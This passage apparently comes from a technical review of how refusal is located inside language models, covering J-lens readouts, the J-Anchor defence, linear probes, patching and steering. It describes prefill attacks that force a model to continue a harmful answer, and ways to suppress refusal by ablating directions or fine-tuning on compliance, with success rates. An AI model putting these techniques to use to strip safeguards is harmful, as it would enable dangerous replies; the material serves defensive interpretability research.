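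The last row is harder to interpret. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that removing the refusal direction damaged the model's recognition of danger, but their list of safety words covers refusal as well as risk and illegality. Removing the direction might have taken "cannot" out of the J-lens lists while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact along some other direction. That would fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harm and refusal separately. Counting the refusal words and the danger words separately would help settle this.

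Words of compliance are ambiguous too. In Gemma-2-9B they are more common on forbidden requests than on harmless ones, although the model refuses nearly all the forbidden requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of polite refusal. For example, "help" appears in both "I'd be happy to help" and "I can't help with that".

The readout barely works in very small models. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) applies a similar protocol to four pairs of base and tuned models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The tuned 135-million-parameter model has a mean SafetyAUC of 0.58, with a spread of about 0.11 over five fits of the lens differing only in random seed. The tuned 360-million-parameter model scores 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Some of this may be fitting noise, because Mosafer estimates each Jacobian from eight random vectors per text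 instead of computing every row.

The same study trained a 500-million-parameter base model on pairs of refusals and compliant replies. The model learned to refuse, but its SafetyAUC fell to chance. Unless a noisy lens caused that result, a model can refuse even when words about danger or refusal don't become prominent in its J-lens lists.

### J-Anchor's separate directions for refusal and danger

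*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) does separate the two kinds of word. Its method defends against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply so that the model continues an answer it would otherwise have refused.

The method starts with two lists of words, one for refusal (such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable") and one for harmfulness (such as "illegal" and "dangerous"). It takes each word's row of the unembedding matrix, subtracts the average row of the whole vocabulary, and multiplies by the transposed averaged Jacobian. The result is a J-lens vector for that word with the vocabulary average removed. Many of these vectors point in similar directions, so the method uses a singular value decomposition to reduce each list to a few perpendicular axes. It keeps enough refusal axes to account for 90 per cent of the vectors' total squared size, but only the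 strongest harmfulness axis.

A raw score along such an axis means little, because ordinary prompts may also score high on it. The method therefore measures the same axes on 500 benign prompts and their reference replies. If $u$ is an axis of length one and $h$ an activation, the calibrated score is

$$z = \frac{\left\langle h/\|h\|,\; u\right\rangle - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same product on the benign text, computed separately for each layer and type of position. A score of 2 means that the activation lies two benign standard deviations above the benign average.

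Calibration avoids some errors of a plain J-lens reading. Subtracting $\mu$ removes any constant bias toward certain words. Scaling the axes to length one partly undoes the dilution of conditional effects, because a J-lens vector that averaging has only shortened still points the same way. Calibration can't correct a vector whose direction has been changed by averaging.

The method measures its reference scores, called the anchor, at the token that names the assistant's role in the chat template. This token comes after the whole request and before the attacker's text, so its activation depends only on the request. Yang, Zhao and Li then track the refusal and harmfulness scores through the forced opening. Both scores weaken as the opening gets longer. By the end, refusal has fallen to its benign average, while harmfulness is still above its benign average and remains detectable as the model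 continues writing. When an attack fails, the refusal score recovers more strongly during the reply. These results are the clearest J-lens evidence that the scores for danger words and refusal words can diverge on a single request.

J-Anchor then pushes the refusal scores back up. Each refusal axis $i$ gets the target

$$z_i^\star = \rho\,\max(z_{\text{refusal},i},\; z_{\text{harm}}),$$

where both scores come from the anchor and $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. At every forced token, the method adds enough of the axis to the activation to make up the shortfall. During the model's own writing it does so only if the refusal score has dropped below its value at the anchor.

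Suppose an axis scores 1.5 for refusal at the anchor, harmfulness scores 2, and $\rho$ is 3. The target is then 6, four times the original refusal score. The method therefore usually amplifies refusal rather than "restoring" it, and it can create a refusal signal from harmfulness alone. If the model then refuses, this shows that a strong push along these axes produces refusals, but not that the original, weaker signal made the model refuse before the attack.

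A gate triggers the intervention if the larger of the two main anchor scores, averaged over three layers, exceeds 0.75. The results below use the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the same forbidden requests as in *Silent Alarm*, with a short forced opening. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe, and have no forced opening.

| Model | Harmful replies under attack | With J-Anchor | Harmless requests refused | With J-Anchor |
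|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

On OKTest, a second set of harmless requests, refusals rise by between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points. The increases are small mostly because the gate stays closed, which leaves the model unchanged. They therefore give little evidence of how the refusal axes would affect a harmless request if the method applied them.

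Yang, Zhao and Li also replaced the J-lens axes with other directions. The next table gives the share of harmful replies when the forced opening is 500 tokens long:

| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Random | 80.5% | 0.3% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Logit lens, same refusal words | 79.9% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
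| Mean difference between harmful and benign prompts | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 17.9% |
| J-lens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

A random push works almost as well as the J-lens axes in Gemma 4, so the Gemma 4 result is not evidence about refusal. The classifier checks only for harmful content, and a large push may disrupt the model enough that it stops producing any. The direction of the push clearly matters in the other three models. The logit lens does far worse than the J-lens in Llama, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the logit-lens version uses J-Anchor's default strength. The mean difference, whose strength the researchers did tune, comes close to the J-lens without using any words.

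I would take this as good evidence that J-lens refusal directions can influence whether these three models refuse.

J-Anchor provides poor evidence about which layer matters for refusal, because in a single run it intervenes at every layer with a lens between 40 and 85 per cent of depth, which would be roughly layers 13 to 27 of a 32-layer model. The gate uses the three layers where the anchor score best separates harmful from benign development prompts. These are the best layers for prediction, and the paper doesn't name them.

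### Refusals longer than one token

J-Anchor's word lists contain only single tokens. For "can't", the method adds the word's last token, which in many tokenisers is "'t". A sentence such as "I can't help with that" has no J-lens vector, and its individual tokens are poor substitutes because "I", "can" and "help" all occur in compliant replies.

Averaging the vectors of the pieces doesn't solve this, because an average ignores word order. "Safe, not dangerous" and "dangerous, not safe" would get nearly the same vector.

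*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) introduces an extension called Concept Lens. Its first stage looks for candidate phrases. It takes highly ranked words from the J-lens list as possible first tokens, shows the model the original prompt with one of these tokens, and lets the model complete the phrase. In a prompt that describes a black hole without naming it, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, and the model completes it to "black hole".

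The second stage gives each candidate phrase a vector. The model reads a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by a statement that the capital of France is Paris. The method averages the activations over that neutral statement and subtracts the usual activations at those positions, which leaves a trace of the remembered phrase. It then finds a vector at the layer under study with nearly the same J-lens effect as the trace and scores how well that vector matches the original activation.

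In a test on 2,400 fill-in prompts with a hidden intermediate phrase, the correct phrase reached the top ten for 36.6 per cent of prompts, averaged over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Starting from the R-lens instead of the J-lens raised this to 54.5 per cent. An older method that needs a list of phrases in advance reached 21.7 per cent. Finding candidates seems to be the main difficulty, because when Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of prompts.

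This is promising for refusal because researchers already know which phrases to look for. They could enter "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help" by hand and skip the first stage, which is weaker. Relying on that stage to find the phrases would be riskier. "I" is a poor clue to what follows, and the model would complete it after running all its layers on the harmful prompt, so a refusal among the candidates would show only that the complete model refuses.

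The scores would still need checking. The fixed text is an instruction to remember a phrase, so a vector for remembering "I can't help with that" might match any prompt where someone declines something, such as a story about a refused loan. A fair test would score the phrase on harmful requests that the model refuses, on similar requests that it answers, and on stories about refusals. Adding the vector to an activation should also make the model refuse more often. The fill-in benchmark tests hidden facts, so it doesn't show whether the vector would pass either test.

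A phrase-level lens may help only modestly with refusals that have a stock opening. For models that learn from written examples of refusals, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that the training signal from the first token of a refusal accounts for much of the structure of the refusal direction, although later tokens may add further directions. The lens might help more with refusals that begin by deflecting or objecting, which tracing "I" or "Sorry" tends to miss.

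### J-lens readings and patching on the same refusals

None of these studies compares J-lens readings of refusal with activation patching, layer by layer, on the same prompts. The closest comparison is on the arithmetic prompt in Opus 4.5, where the two methods agreed on depth, but that prompt has no rule about when to decline.

Prosvirnin and colleagues say that their layer scores are correlational and that a causal claim would need patching or ablation. They also mention restoring the original weights in a few layers of a compressed model, choosing the layers by the refusal direction instead of the J-lens, but their wording leaves it unclear whether they ran this experiment.

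Mosafer comes closer to a test of layers. For each layer, the study takes the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts and measures how strongly the J-lens carries that direction towards the output, compared with a random direction. A value of 1 means it carries both equally strongly. In the 135-million-parameter pair, the value peaks at about 2.8 in both models, but the peak is at layer 12 in the base model and layer 19 in the tuned one. Mosafer also tested steering, which adds a direction to the activations to see how the output changes, and reports that the results show these profiles to be "descriptive, not causal". The later peak therefore does not establish that tuning moved the important layer.

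The open-model replication *JLence* does not test refusal, but its other experiments show how such a test could go wrong. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction in Gemma-2-9b-it also made the model give Beijing as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 72 per cent. Removing 40 J-space directions from the same model reduced its multi-step reasoning by 36 per cent, but removing 40 random directions reduced it by 32 per cent. In models of this size, an edit to the "Sorry" direction could easily affect more than refusal, and researchers would need to compare its effect with that of an equally large random edit.

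J-Anchor already has most of what a first test would need, including the random control. Applying its correction one layer at a time would show whether the layers with the highest refusal scores are also the ones where the correction changes the reply.

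## What linear probes find, and what they cannot show

Linear probes, like the mean-difference direction in the J-Anchor comparison, are built from prompts that a researcher has labelled, so researchers can use them to look for signals that no single word describes.

### From labelled prompts to a curve over layers

A researcher gives each prompt a label $y$ of 1 or 0, runs the model once per prompt and stores the activation $h$ at one position in every layer. At each layer, logistic regression then looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best fit

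$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training a linear probe doesn't change the model. An activation has thousands of numbers and there are often only a few hundred prompts, so the probe can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts. Researchers therefore use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they split the prompts into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and rotate until each group has been the test group once. They plot the accuracy or ROC-AUC on held-out prompts for each layer as a curve.

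The weights also give a direction in the residual stream. *EmoRSS* first rescales each coordinate to a standard deviation of one, so it must then divide each weight by that coordinate's original standard deviation to get the direction in the model's activations. For example, weights of (1, 1) on coordinates with standard deviations 1 and 10 correspond to the direction (1, 0.1).

The layer where a probe scores highest may not locate the signal, because many other layers can score almost as well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports each probe's best layer together with the range of layers that score within one standard deviation of it, measured across folds. In the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for declined questions peaks at layer 28, with a range of 16 to 28. A probe for correct answers to obscure questions peaks at layer 7, but its range is 1 to 28, so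 the peak doesn't locate the signal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm and found high scores across the layers of two chat models, which also doesn't single out any layer.

Even a steep rise in probe accuracy across layers should be interpreted carefully. The input vectors at all positions together contain the whole prompt, and the prompt determines how likely the model is to refuse. Later layers can't add information about the refusal. They can only move it to the readout position and rearrange it so that a weighted sum can extract it, and the curve measures how well a weighted sum does so at each layer.

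### Refusal probes at two positions

*EmoRSS* compares refusal probes at the last token of the user's turn with probes at the end of the assistant prefix, the template text that opens the model's reply. The probes use 256 base requests per model, and all versions of a request are in the same fold so that a probe can't score well by recognising a request from its training set.

| ROC-AUC for refusal | Layer | End of user turn | End of assistant prefix |
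|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

These small gaps mean that the probe on the assistant prefix wrongly ranks 0.2 per cent of pairs in Llama, compared with 1.2 per cent for the user turn, and 1.0 per cent in Qwen, compared with 1.9. In early and middle layers, the two positions are about equal, with the user turn slightly ahead. The assistant prefix is ahead at every layer from 15 onward in Llama and from 18 onward in Qwen, and its lead grows with depth. The table uses the layers where the prefix probe did best, which may slightly overstate its performance, but the crossover doesn't depend on that choice.

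The prefix's growing lead is consistent with the model forming its refusal at the prefix, starting around the middle of the network, but it doesn't show that the refusal is settled at layer 15 or 18.

Nor does it show that the probes detect refusal rather than harm. On the validation half of the dataset, without the emotional wording, Llama refused about 17 per cent of benign requests and answered none of the harmful ones. Suppose a readout gives 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every benign one, and contains nothing else. It ranks each refused harmful request above each answered benign one. It ties on the refused benign requests, and ties count as half. With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, its ROC-AUC as a predictor of refusal would be

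$$\frac{1 + 0.17\times 0.5}{1+0.17} \approx 0.93.$$

Qwen refused about 6 per cent of benign requests and answered under 2 per cent of harmful ones, so the same calculation gives about 0.96. If the half of the data used for training is similar, a probe that only separated harmful requests from benign ones, without error, would come close to the reported scores. A probe that measured degrees of harm could score higher still, because the benign requests that a model refuses probably look more dangerous than the ones it answers.

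### Prompts where harm and refusal come apart

Zhao and colleagues separate harmfulness from refusal by testing on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. The harmless requests come from XSTest.

They don't train a classifier. At each layer they compute the mean activation of refused harmful requests, $\mu_R$, and of answered harmless ones, $\mu_A$, and score a new activation by

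$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A).$$

A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. Only the conflicting prompts can show whether the score follows harm or refusal:

| Prompt | If the score follows harm | If the score follows refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless, refused | Negative | Positive |

In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, the average score at the last token of the instruction tracks whether the instruction is harmful, across the layers. At the last token of the template, it tracks whether the model refuses, from early layers onward in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

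In Llama-2, the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the template also differ, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama-2, from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2. These tokens therefore contribute to refusal, but all three models still refuse most harmful requests without them.

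However, these averages leave out a lot of variation. Zhao and colleagues also use the harm score as a classifier. They average it over all layers at the last instruction token and classify a request as harmful if the result is positive. The table gives the share of conflicting prompts that this method classifies correctly.

| | Harmless, refused | Harmful, answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
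| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

In Llama-3 and Qwen2, more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests that the model answers fall on the harmless side. The model may not represent these requests as harmful, or the benchmark may count some fairly mild requests as harmful. Either way, the claim that models recognise harm and answer anyway is well supported for Llama-2 but much less so for Llama-3 and Qwen2. There is stronger evidence that models refuse requests they represent as harmless.

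Probes can also still detect harm after refusal behaviour changes. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained harm probes on base models in four families. The probes ranked prompts about as well in a chat model and a distilled reasoning model descended from each base model as in the base model itself, even though the direction that best separated the prompts had rotated by up to 35 degrees. Training on a base model gives a probe little information about the chat model's refusals, so the probe must rely mostly on properties of the request.

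### Harm, or words that sound harmful

Those properties may be quite superficial. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that harm probes generalise poorly to new kinds of data, and that simple classifiers based on short word sequences do about as well. Their controlled experiments traced the probes' success to trigger words and how the instructions were phrased.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 300 benign ones from Alpaca. Its probes separate them well in several versions of Llama-3-8B that differ in how safe their replies are. But the paper acknowledges that differences in source, topic or phrasing between the two datasets could explain the result.

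Probes seem to detect more than keywords. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, they clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A researcher using such a probe could find the layer at which "kill" becomes easy to detect in "how to kill the lights" and mistake it for the layer at which the model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

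### A probe for questions the model can't answer

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* addresses this problem by comparing each probe with classifiers that see only the question. It studies a different kind of refusal, in which the model declines to answer factual questions. Of 784 such questions, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. The probe predicts from the last prompt token whether the model will decline or give a wrong answer. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the study's assumed training cutoff, so the paper also repeats the test using only questions about events after that date.

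| Accuracy, declined versus wrong | All 549 questions | After the cutoff only (393) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "wrong" | 73.2% | 62.6% |
| Best classifier using only the question | 82.0% | 77.4% |
| Probe at layer 28 | 89.4% | 87.0% |

In the first column, the words of the question account for about half of the probe's gain over guessing. The remaining 7.4 points, or 9.6 after the cutoff, are evidence that the model has computed something that the simpler classifiers can't get from the text. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the probe uses the best of 29 sets of activations.

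The top ten tokens for this probe's direction are all forms of "as". The eleventh is "there", the next most common way for this model to begin a refusal. Since the probe works best on the final normalised vector, one multiplication away from the logits, it seems to detect mainly the word the model is about to write, which a logit lens could have shown without any labels.

The direction also depends on how one calculates it, even with the same activations and labels. Work on safety refusal usually uses a difference of means, which here is the mean activation for declined questions minus the mean for wrong answers. This gives a direction about 63 degrees from the probe's, and the two share only one of their top ten tokens. The difference-of-means tokens include "current" and "currently", so that direction reflects the topic of recent events as well as refusal. Both directions are reasonable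 candidates for "the refusal direction".

These questions are harmless, and the model declines them because it lacks the information to answer. The paper explicitly leaves open whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusals. The peak at the last layer is therefore little evidence of where safety refusals arise in a model, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

### Information the model doesn't use

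A standard objection to probing is that a probe may succeed on information that does not affect the model's behaviour. In the invented model from the opening section, for example, nothing uses the harm number H after layer 16, but no layer erases it, so a harm probe at the last prompt token remains perfectly accurate through to the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with small language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version was trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such model with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 per cent for the same architecture trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors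 instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 per cent, where chance is 50.

A chat model learns a lot about danger from pretraining, and its refusals presumably depend on some of that knowledge. But even if a linear probe can detect harm at layer 20, that doesn't show that refusals depend on the information at that layer, or on the direction the probe uses.

Two of the Qwen3-1.7B probes had similar accuracy, but their directions had very different effects on the model's output. The probe trained on the final vector after normalisation reached 89.4 per cent accuracy, and the one trained on the same vector before normalisation reached 88.9 per cent. Adding the first probe's direction to the model's activations produced a refusal opening on 92 per cent of questions that the model had got wrong, while adding an equal amount of the second's produced one on only 41 per cent.

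### Control tasks as a partial reply

A probe may also be accurate only because it has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word instead gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "bomb" might always be 7 and "pie" always 31. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

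| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network is no better than a linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. The check also affects which layer looks best for parts of speech. In ELMo, the language model under study, the first layer is slightly more accurate than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second is more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

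*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for language tasks because they give each word one fixed label, while real words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

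If a control for refusal probes gives each request its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of unseen requests. Control accuracy is then about 50 per cent however well the probe memorises, so subtracting it from the real accuracy adds no information. A more useful control would give a random label to each topic or trigger word that recurs across the folds, and test whether the probe can learn those labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) instead uses shuffled labels and random directions as controls for directions computed from mean differences on a separate set of prompts.

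Even an ideal control would not show that a model uses the property a probe finds. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Ravichander and colleagues kept the words in their probe's test set out of its training set, so memorising words can't explain why the probe could read tense. Their models encoded tense even though it was no use for the task. To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) intervenes on the representation, removing the property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

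### Labels or vocabulary

Probes and lenses fail in different ways because probes rely on labelled examples, while lenses rely on the model's vocabulary. A probe is trained to find only the distinction in its labels, but it can find a direction that corresponds to no word. The direction for correct answers in Qwen3-1.7B may be an example. The probe reaches 82.4 per cent accuracy at layer 18, but the unembedding matrix maps its direction mostly to generic word fragments. This example is weak, though, because a classifier given only the question and its category already reaches 80.0 per cent.

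A logit lens or J-lens needs no labels, so it can reveal something the researcher didn't think to look for, such as "illegal" where they expected "sorry". It can't show a concept that has no token in the vocabulary, and some of the researcher's assumptions still affect the result because they choose which words count as refusal.

Suppose a refusal probe succeeds at layer 14, but no lens shows a refusal word until layer 22. The model may already represent its refusal at layer 14 in a form that has no word, or the lens may be missing a refusal word that is there. The probe may instead be detecting harm, which prompts with conflicting harm and refusal labels would reveal, or the wording of the request, which a classifier trained only on the text would help to detect. Even if the probe passes both checks, the later layers may ignore its direction. Testing this requires changing the activation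 at layer 14 and running the rest of the model.

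## What patching, ablation and steering show about the layers that matter

Researchers can change an activation in three main ways. They can patch in an activation from another run, ablate a direction or a component, or steer by adding a direction.

### Activation patching on a matched pair

Patching works best on two prompts that line up token by token, such as the bomb and pie requests.

1. Run the model on the bomb request and store the activation at every layer and token position.
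2. Run it on the pie request and record the refusal score.
3. Run the pie request again, but at one layer and position replace the activation with the stored one from the bomb run. The later layers then compute from the altered state.
4. Record the new refusal score and express the change as a share of the gap between the two requests:

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{pie}}}{s_{\text{bomb}} - s_{\text{pie}}}.$$

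5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the pie request's score, and 1 means the pie request now scores like the bomb request. In the invented example from the opening section, the refusal scores were +4 for the bomb and −7 for the pie. If a patch raises the pie score to −1.5, the effect is 5.5 / 11 = 0.5. The score is still negative, so "Sure" still outranks "Sorry" and the reply may not change. The formula also becomes unstable when the two prompts have similar scores, because it divides by a number close to zero.

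*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses a measure of this kind but patches the other way, from the harmless run into the harmful one. Replacing the bomb run's activation with the one from the pie run tests whether the refusal depends on the bomb activation. Patching the bomb activation into the pie run instead tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal.

*Refusal mechanisms* did this on Llama-2-7b-chat with 16 harmful and 16 harmless objects in the same sentence. Three regions of the grid had strong effects:

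- **The object word, in early layers.** Swapping the activation there amounts to swapping "pie" for "bomb" in the prompt.
- **The last prompt token, in late layers.** Swapping there replaces the output almost directly.
- **A bracket in the template marker after the instruction, in layers 5 to 15.** Nothing in the design of the experiment made this result inevitable.

Patching the bracket's activation at layer 9 made the model refuse to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The refusal still mentioned pie, so the patch had carried over something like harmfulness but not the topic of bombs. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) also points to an early position, since its tracing experiments found that refusal was constructed most actively at the token directly after the harmful phrase.

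So the layer where patching has the strongest effect depends on which token is patched. On these prompts, a researcher would have located refusal in the early layers by patching only the object word, and in the late layers by patching only the last token.

### Attribution patching and the averaged lens

Patching every cell takes hundreds of runs per pair. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from derivatives. If $s(h)$ is the refusal score as a function of the activation in one cell, the first-order estimate is

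$$s(h_{\text{bomb}}) - s(h_{\text{pie}}) \approx w^\top J_{\text{pie}}\,(h_{\text{bomb}} - h_{\text{pie}}).$$

Here $J_{\text{pie}}$ is the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to that cell on the pie prompt, and $w$ converts a small change in the final vector into a change in refusal score. One backward pass gives $w^\top J_{\text{pie}}$ for every cell, so the whole grid needs only two ordinary runs and that backward pass.

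Apart from normalisation, the J-lens's refusal score, $w^\top J_\ell h$, has a similar form to the attribution patching estimate. However, it uses the averaged Jacobian instead of the prompt's own, and a whole activation instead of the difference between two activations. Attribution patching also leaves out effects on later positions, which the J-lens includes by default.

Attribution patching is therefore closer to a real intervention, but it can still fail on a conditional refusal. An example is the threshold rule from the section on averaging, where the later layers add $5\max(0, h-2)$ to the logit of "Sorry", with a harm signal $h$ of 1 for the pie and 3 for the bomb.

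| Method | Estimated rise in the "Sorry" logit from $h=1$ to $h=3$ |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 5 (exact) |
| Attribution patching, slope from the pie run | 0 × 2 = 0 |
| Attribution patching, slope from the bomb run | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Averaged Jacobian, slope 0.1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Attribution patching from the pie run misses the effect completely, because a tiny increase in $h$ wouldn't reach the threshold. Integrated gradients averages the slope over many steps between the two activations and gives the correct answer, 2.5 × 2 = 5, but it needs a backward pass for every step.

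Kompella and Mahajan use a related estimate on Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They multiply each prompt's own gradient by the whole activation. In the last layer, the experts raise the refusal logit by 9.5 and attention lowers it by 8.9, and the other layers contribute almost nothing. A simpler method, which passes each component's output straight through the unembedding matrix, gives the same signs but much smaller values, 2.5 and −2.0. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention contributes almost nothing by the simpler method, but the gradient method gives an attention term of −10.2 at layer 40, as large in magnitude as the biggest positive contribution.

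They then tested the gradient estimate for Sarvam-30B by scaling down the last layer's attention output. Halving the output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. If the effect were linear, reducing the output to a quarter should have raised that figure, but it fell to 37 per cent and the model became much worse at predicting general text. The two figures may come from tests on different prompts. The gradient correctly identified which component suppressed refusal, but it couldn't predict the result of a large change.

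### Removing harm and adding harm at layer 16

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, published in September 2026, comes closest to a direct test of when refusal is settled. It takes pairs of requests with nearly the same wording but different degrees of harm, patches content from one into the other at a chosen layer, and measures how far the activation moves along the refusal direction. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

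| Patched layer | Shift when harmful content is removed | Consistent across pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 16 | −0.014 | No |

In Llama, the 95 per cent interval for the shift at layer 16 runs from −0.084 to +0.052, and the shift had the same sign in 51 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The paper concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16. In OLMo-3-7B, which also has 32 layers, removing harmful content at layer 16 still produces a consistent shift of −0.62, so the paper concludes that OLMo's refusal is determined at that layer or later.

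A patch at layer 16 may have little computation left to affect, since the paper also measures refusal at that layer. This can't fully explain the Llama result, though, because the same late patch works in OLMo.

Intervening in the opposite direction also works in Llama, where adding harmful content at layer 16 raises the refusal reading by 0.142 (interval 0.086 to 0.212). A small change to the invented model from the opening section shows how this could happen. Suppose every layer from 12 to 20 sets the refusal number R to 1 if it detects harm and otherwise leaves R unchanged. For a harmful request, R is already 1 by layer 16, so erasing the harm there has no effect. For a harmless request, R is still 0 at layer 16, so adding harm there causes the next layer to set R to 1.

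In such a model, refusals are settled at layer 12, but answers aren't settled until layer 20. "Llama commits before layer 16" would then be true only of its refusals. The experiment doesn't establish whether Llama works this way, but it shows that a claim about a commitment layer needs to specify whether it applies to refusals or answers.

These numbers measure shifts in an internal reading, and the sweep results don't show whether any reply changed. Their size also depends on the set-up, and a fuller set of tests at layer 12 gave −0.57 instead of −0.11. OLMo's result rests on the reading alone, since the model refuses only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests in the paper's graded test. The 36 pairs used at layer 16 in Llama were borderline requests that it refuses about half the time, so whether to refuse a blatant request could be settled at an earlier layer.

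### A harm vector at layer 10 of Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan ask how a harm signal becomes a refusal. They compute a harm direction from harmful and benign prompts, and measure how activations differ between refused and answered requests. The harm direction and this difference are nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The harm direction separates refused from answered requests best at layer 9, and only moderately there. The difference between refused and answered requests grows from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer.

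The size of the harm signal is therefore a poor guide to how much of the refusal the model has computed. Harm and refusal may still be causally connected. In the invented model, H and R are exactly perpendicular because they are different coordinates, yet the model computes R from H.

Kompella and Mahajan tested the causal link by adding the harm vector at layer 10 and using the logit lens to track the log-probability of refusal tokens through the later layers.

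| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| With the vector | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Difference | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

A difference of 1.70 makes the refusal tokens about 5.5 times as probable. Kompella and Mahajan's figures show nearly all of this gain still present at layer 12, although they describe it as fading within about two layers. Most of it is gone by layer 14, and none reaches the output.

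They conclude that a single pass through the model can't turn detected harm into a refusal, but the output figures only weakly support this. A log-probability of −38 means the model is practically certain to write something else at that position, with or without the vector. Sarvam-30B writes a chain of thought before it answers, so the vector could have changed the eventual reply without making a refusal word likely as the next token.

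Adding the vector again at every generated token did produce refusals. At layer 10, it made the model refuse 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had been answering, and only 4 per cent of benign ones. A random vector of the same length had an effect on about 13 per cent. A sweep over layers (with a higher figure for layer 10 than the main test) gave this pattern:

| Layer where the harm vector is added | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
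|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that switch to refusal | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

Kompella and Mahajan interpret the drop after layers 11 and 12 as the point where the model commits. This location is better supported than the one suggested by the fading logit-lens signal, because it is based on what the model eventually wrote. But the drop concerns added harm, so the comparable result in Llama is the +0.142 at layer 16, not the −0.014.

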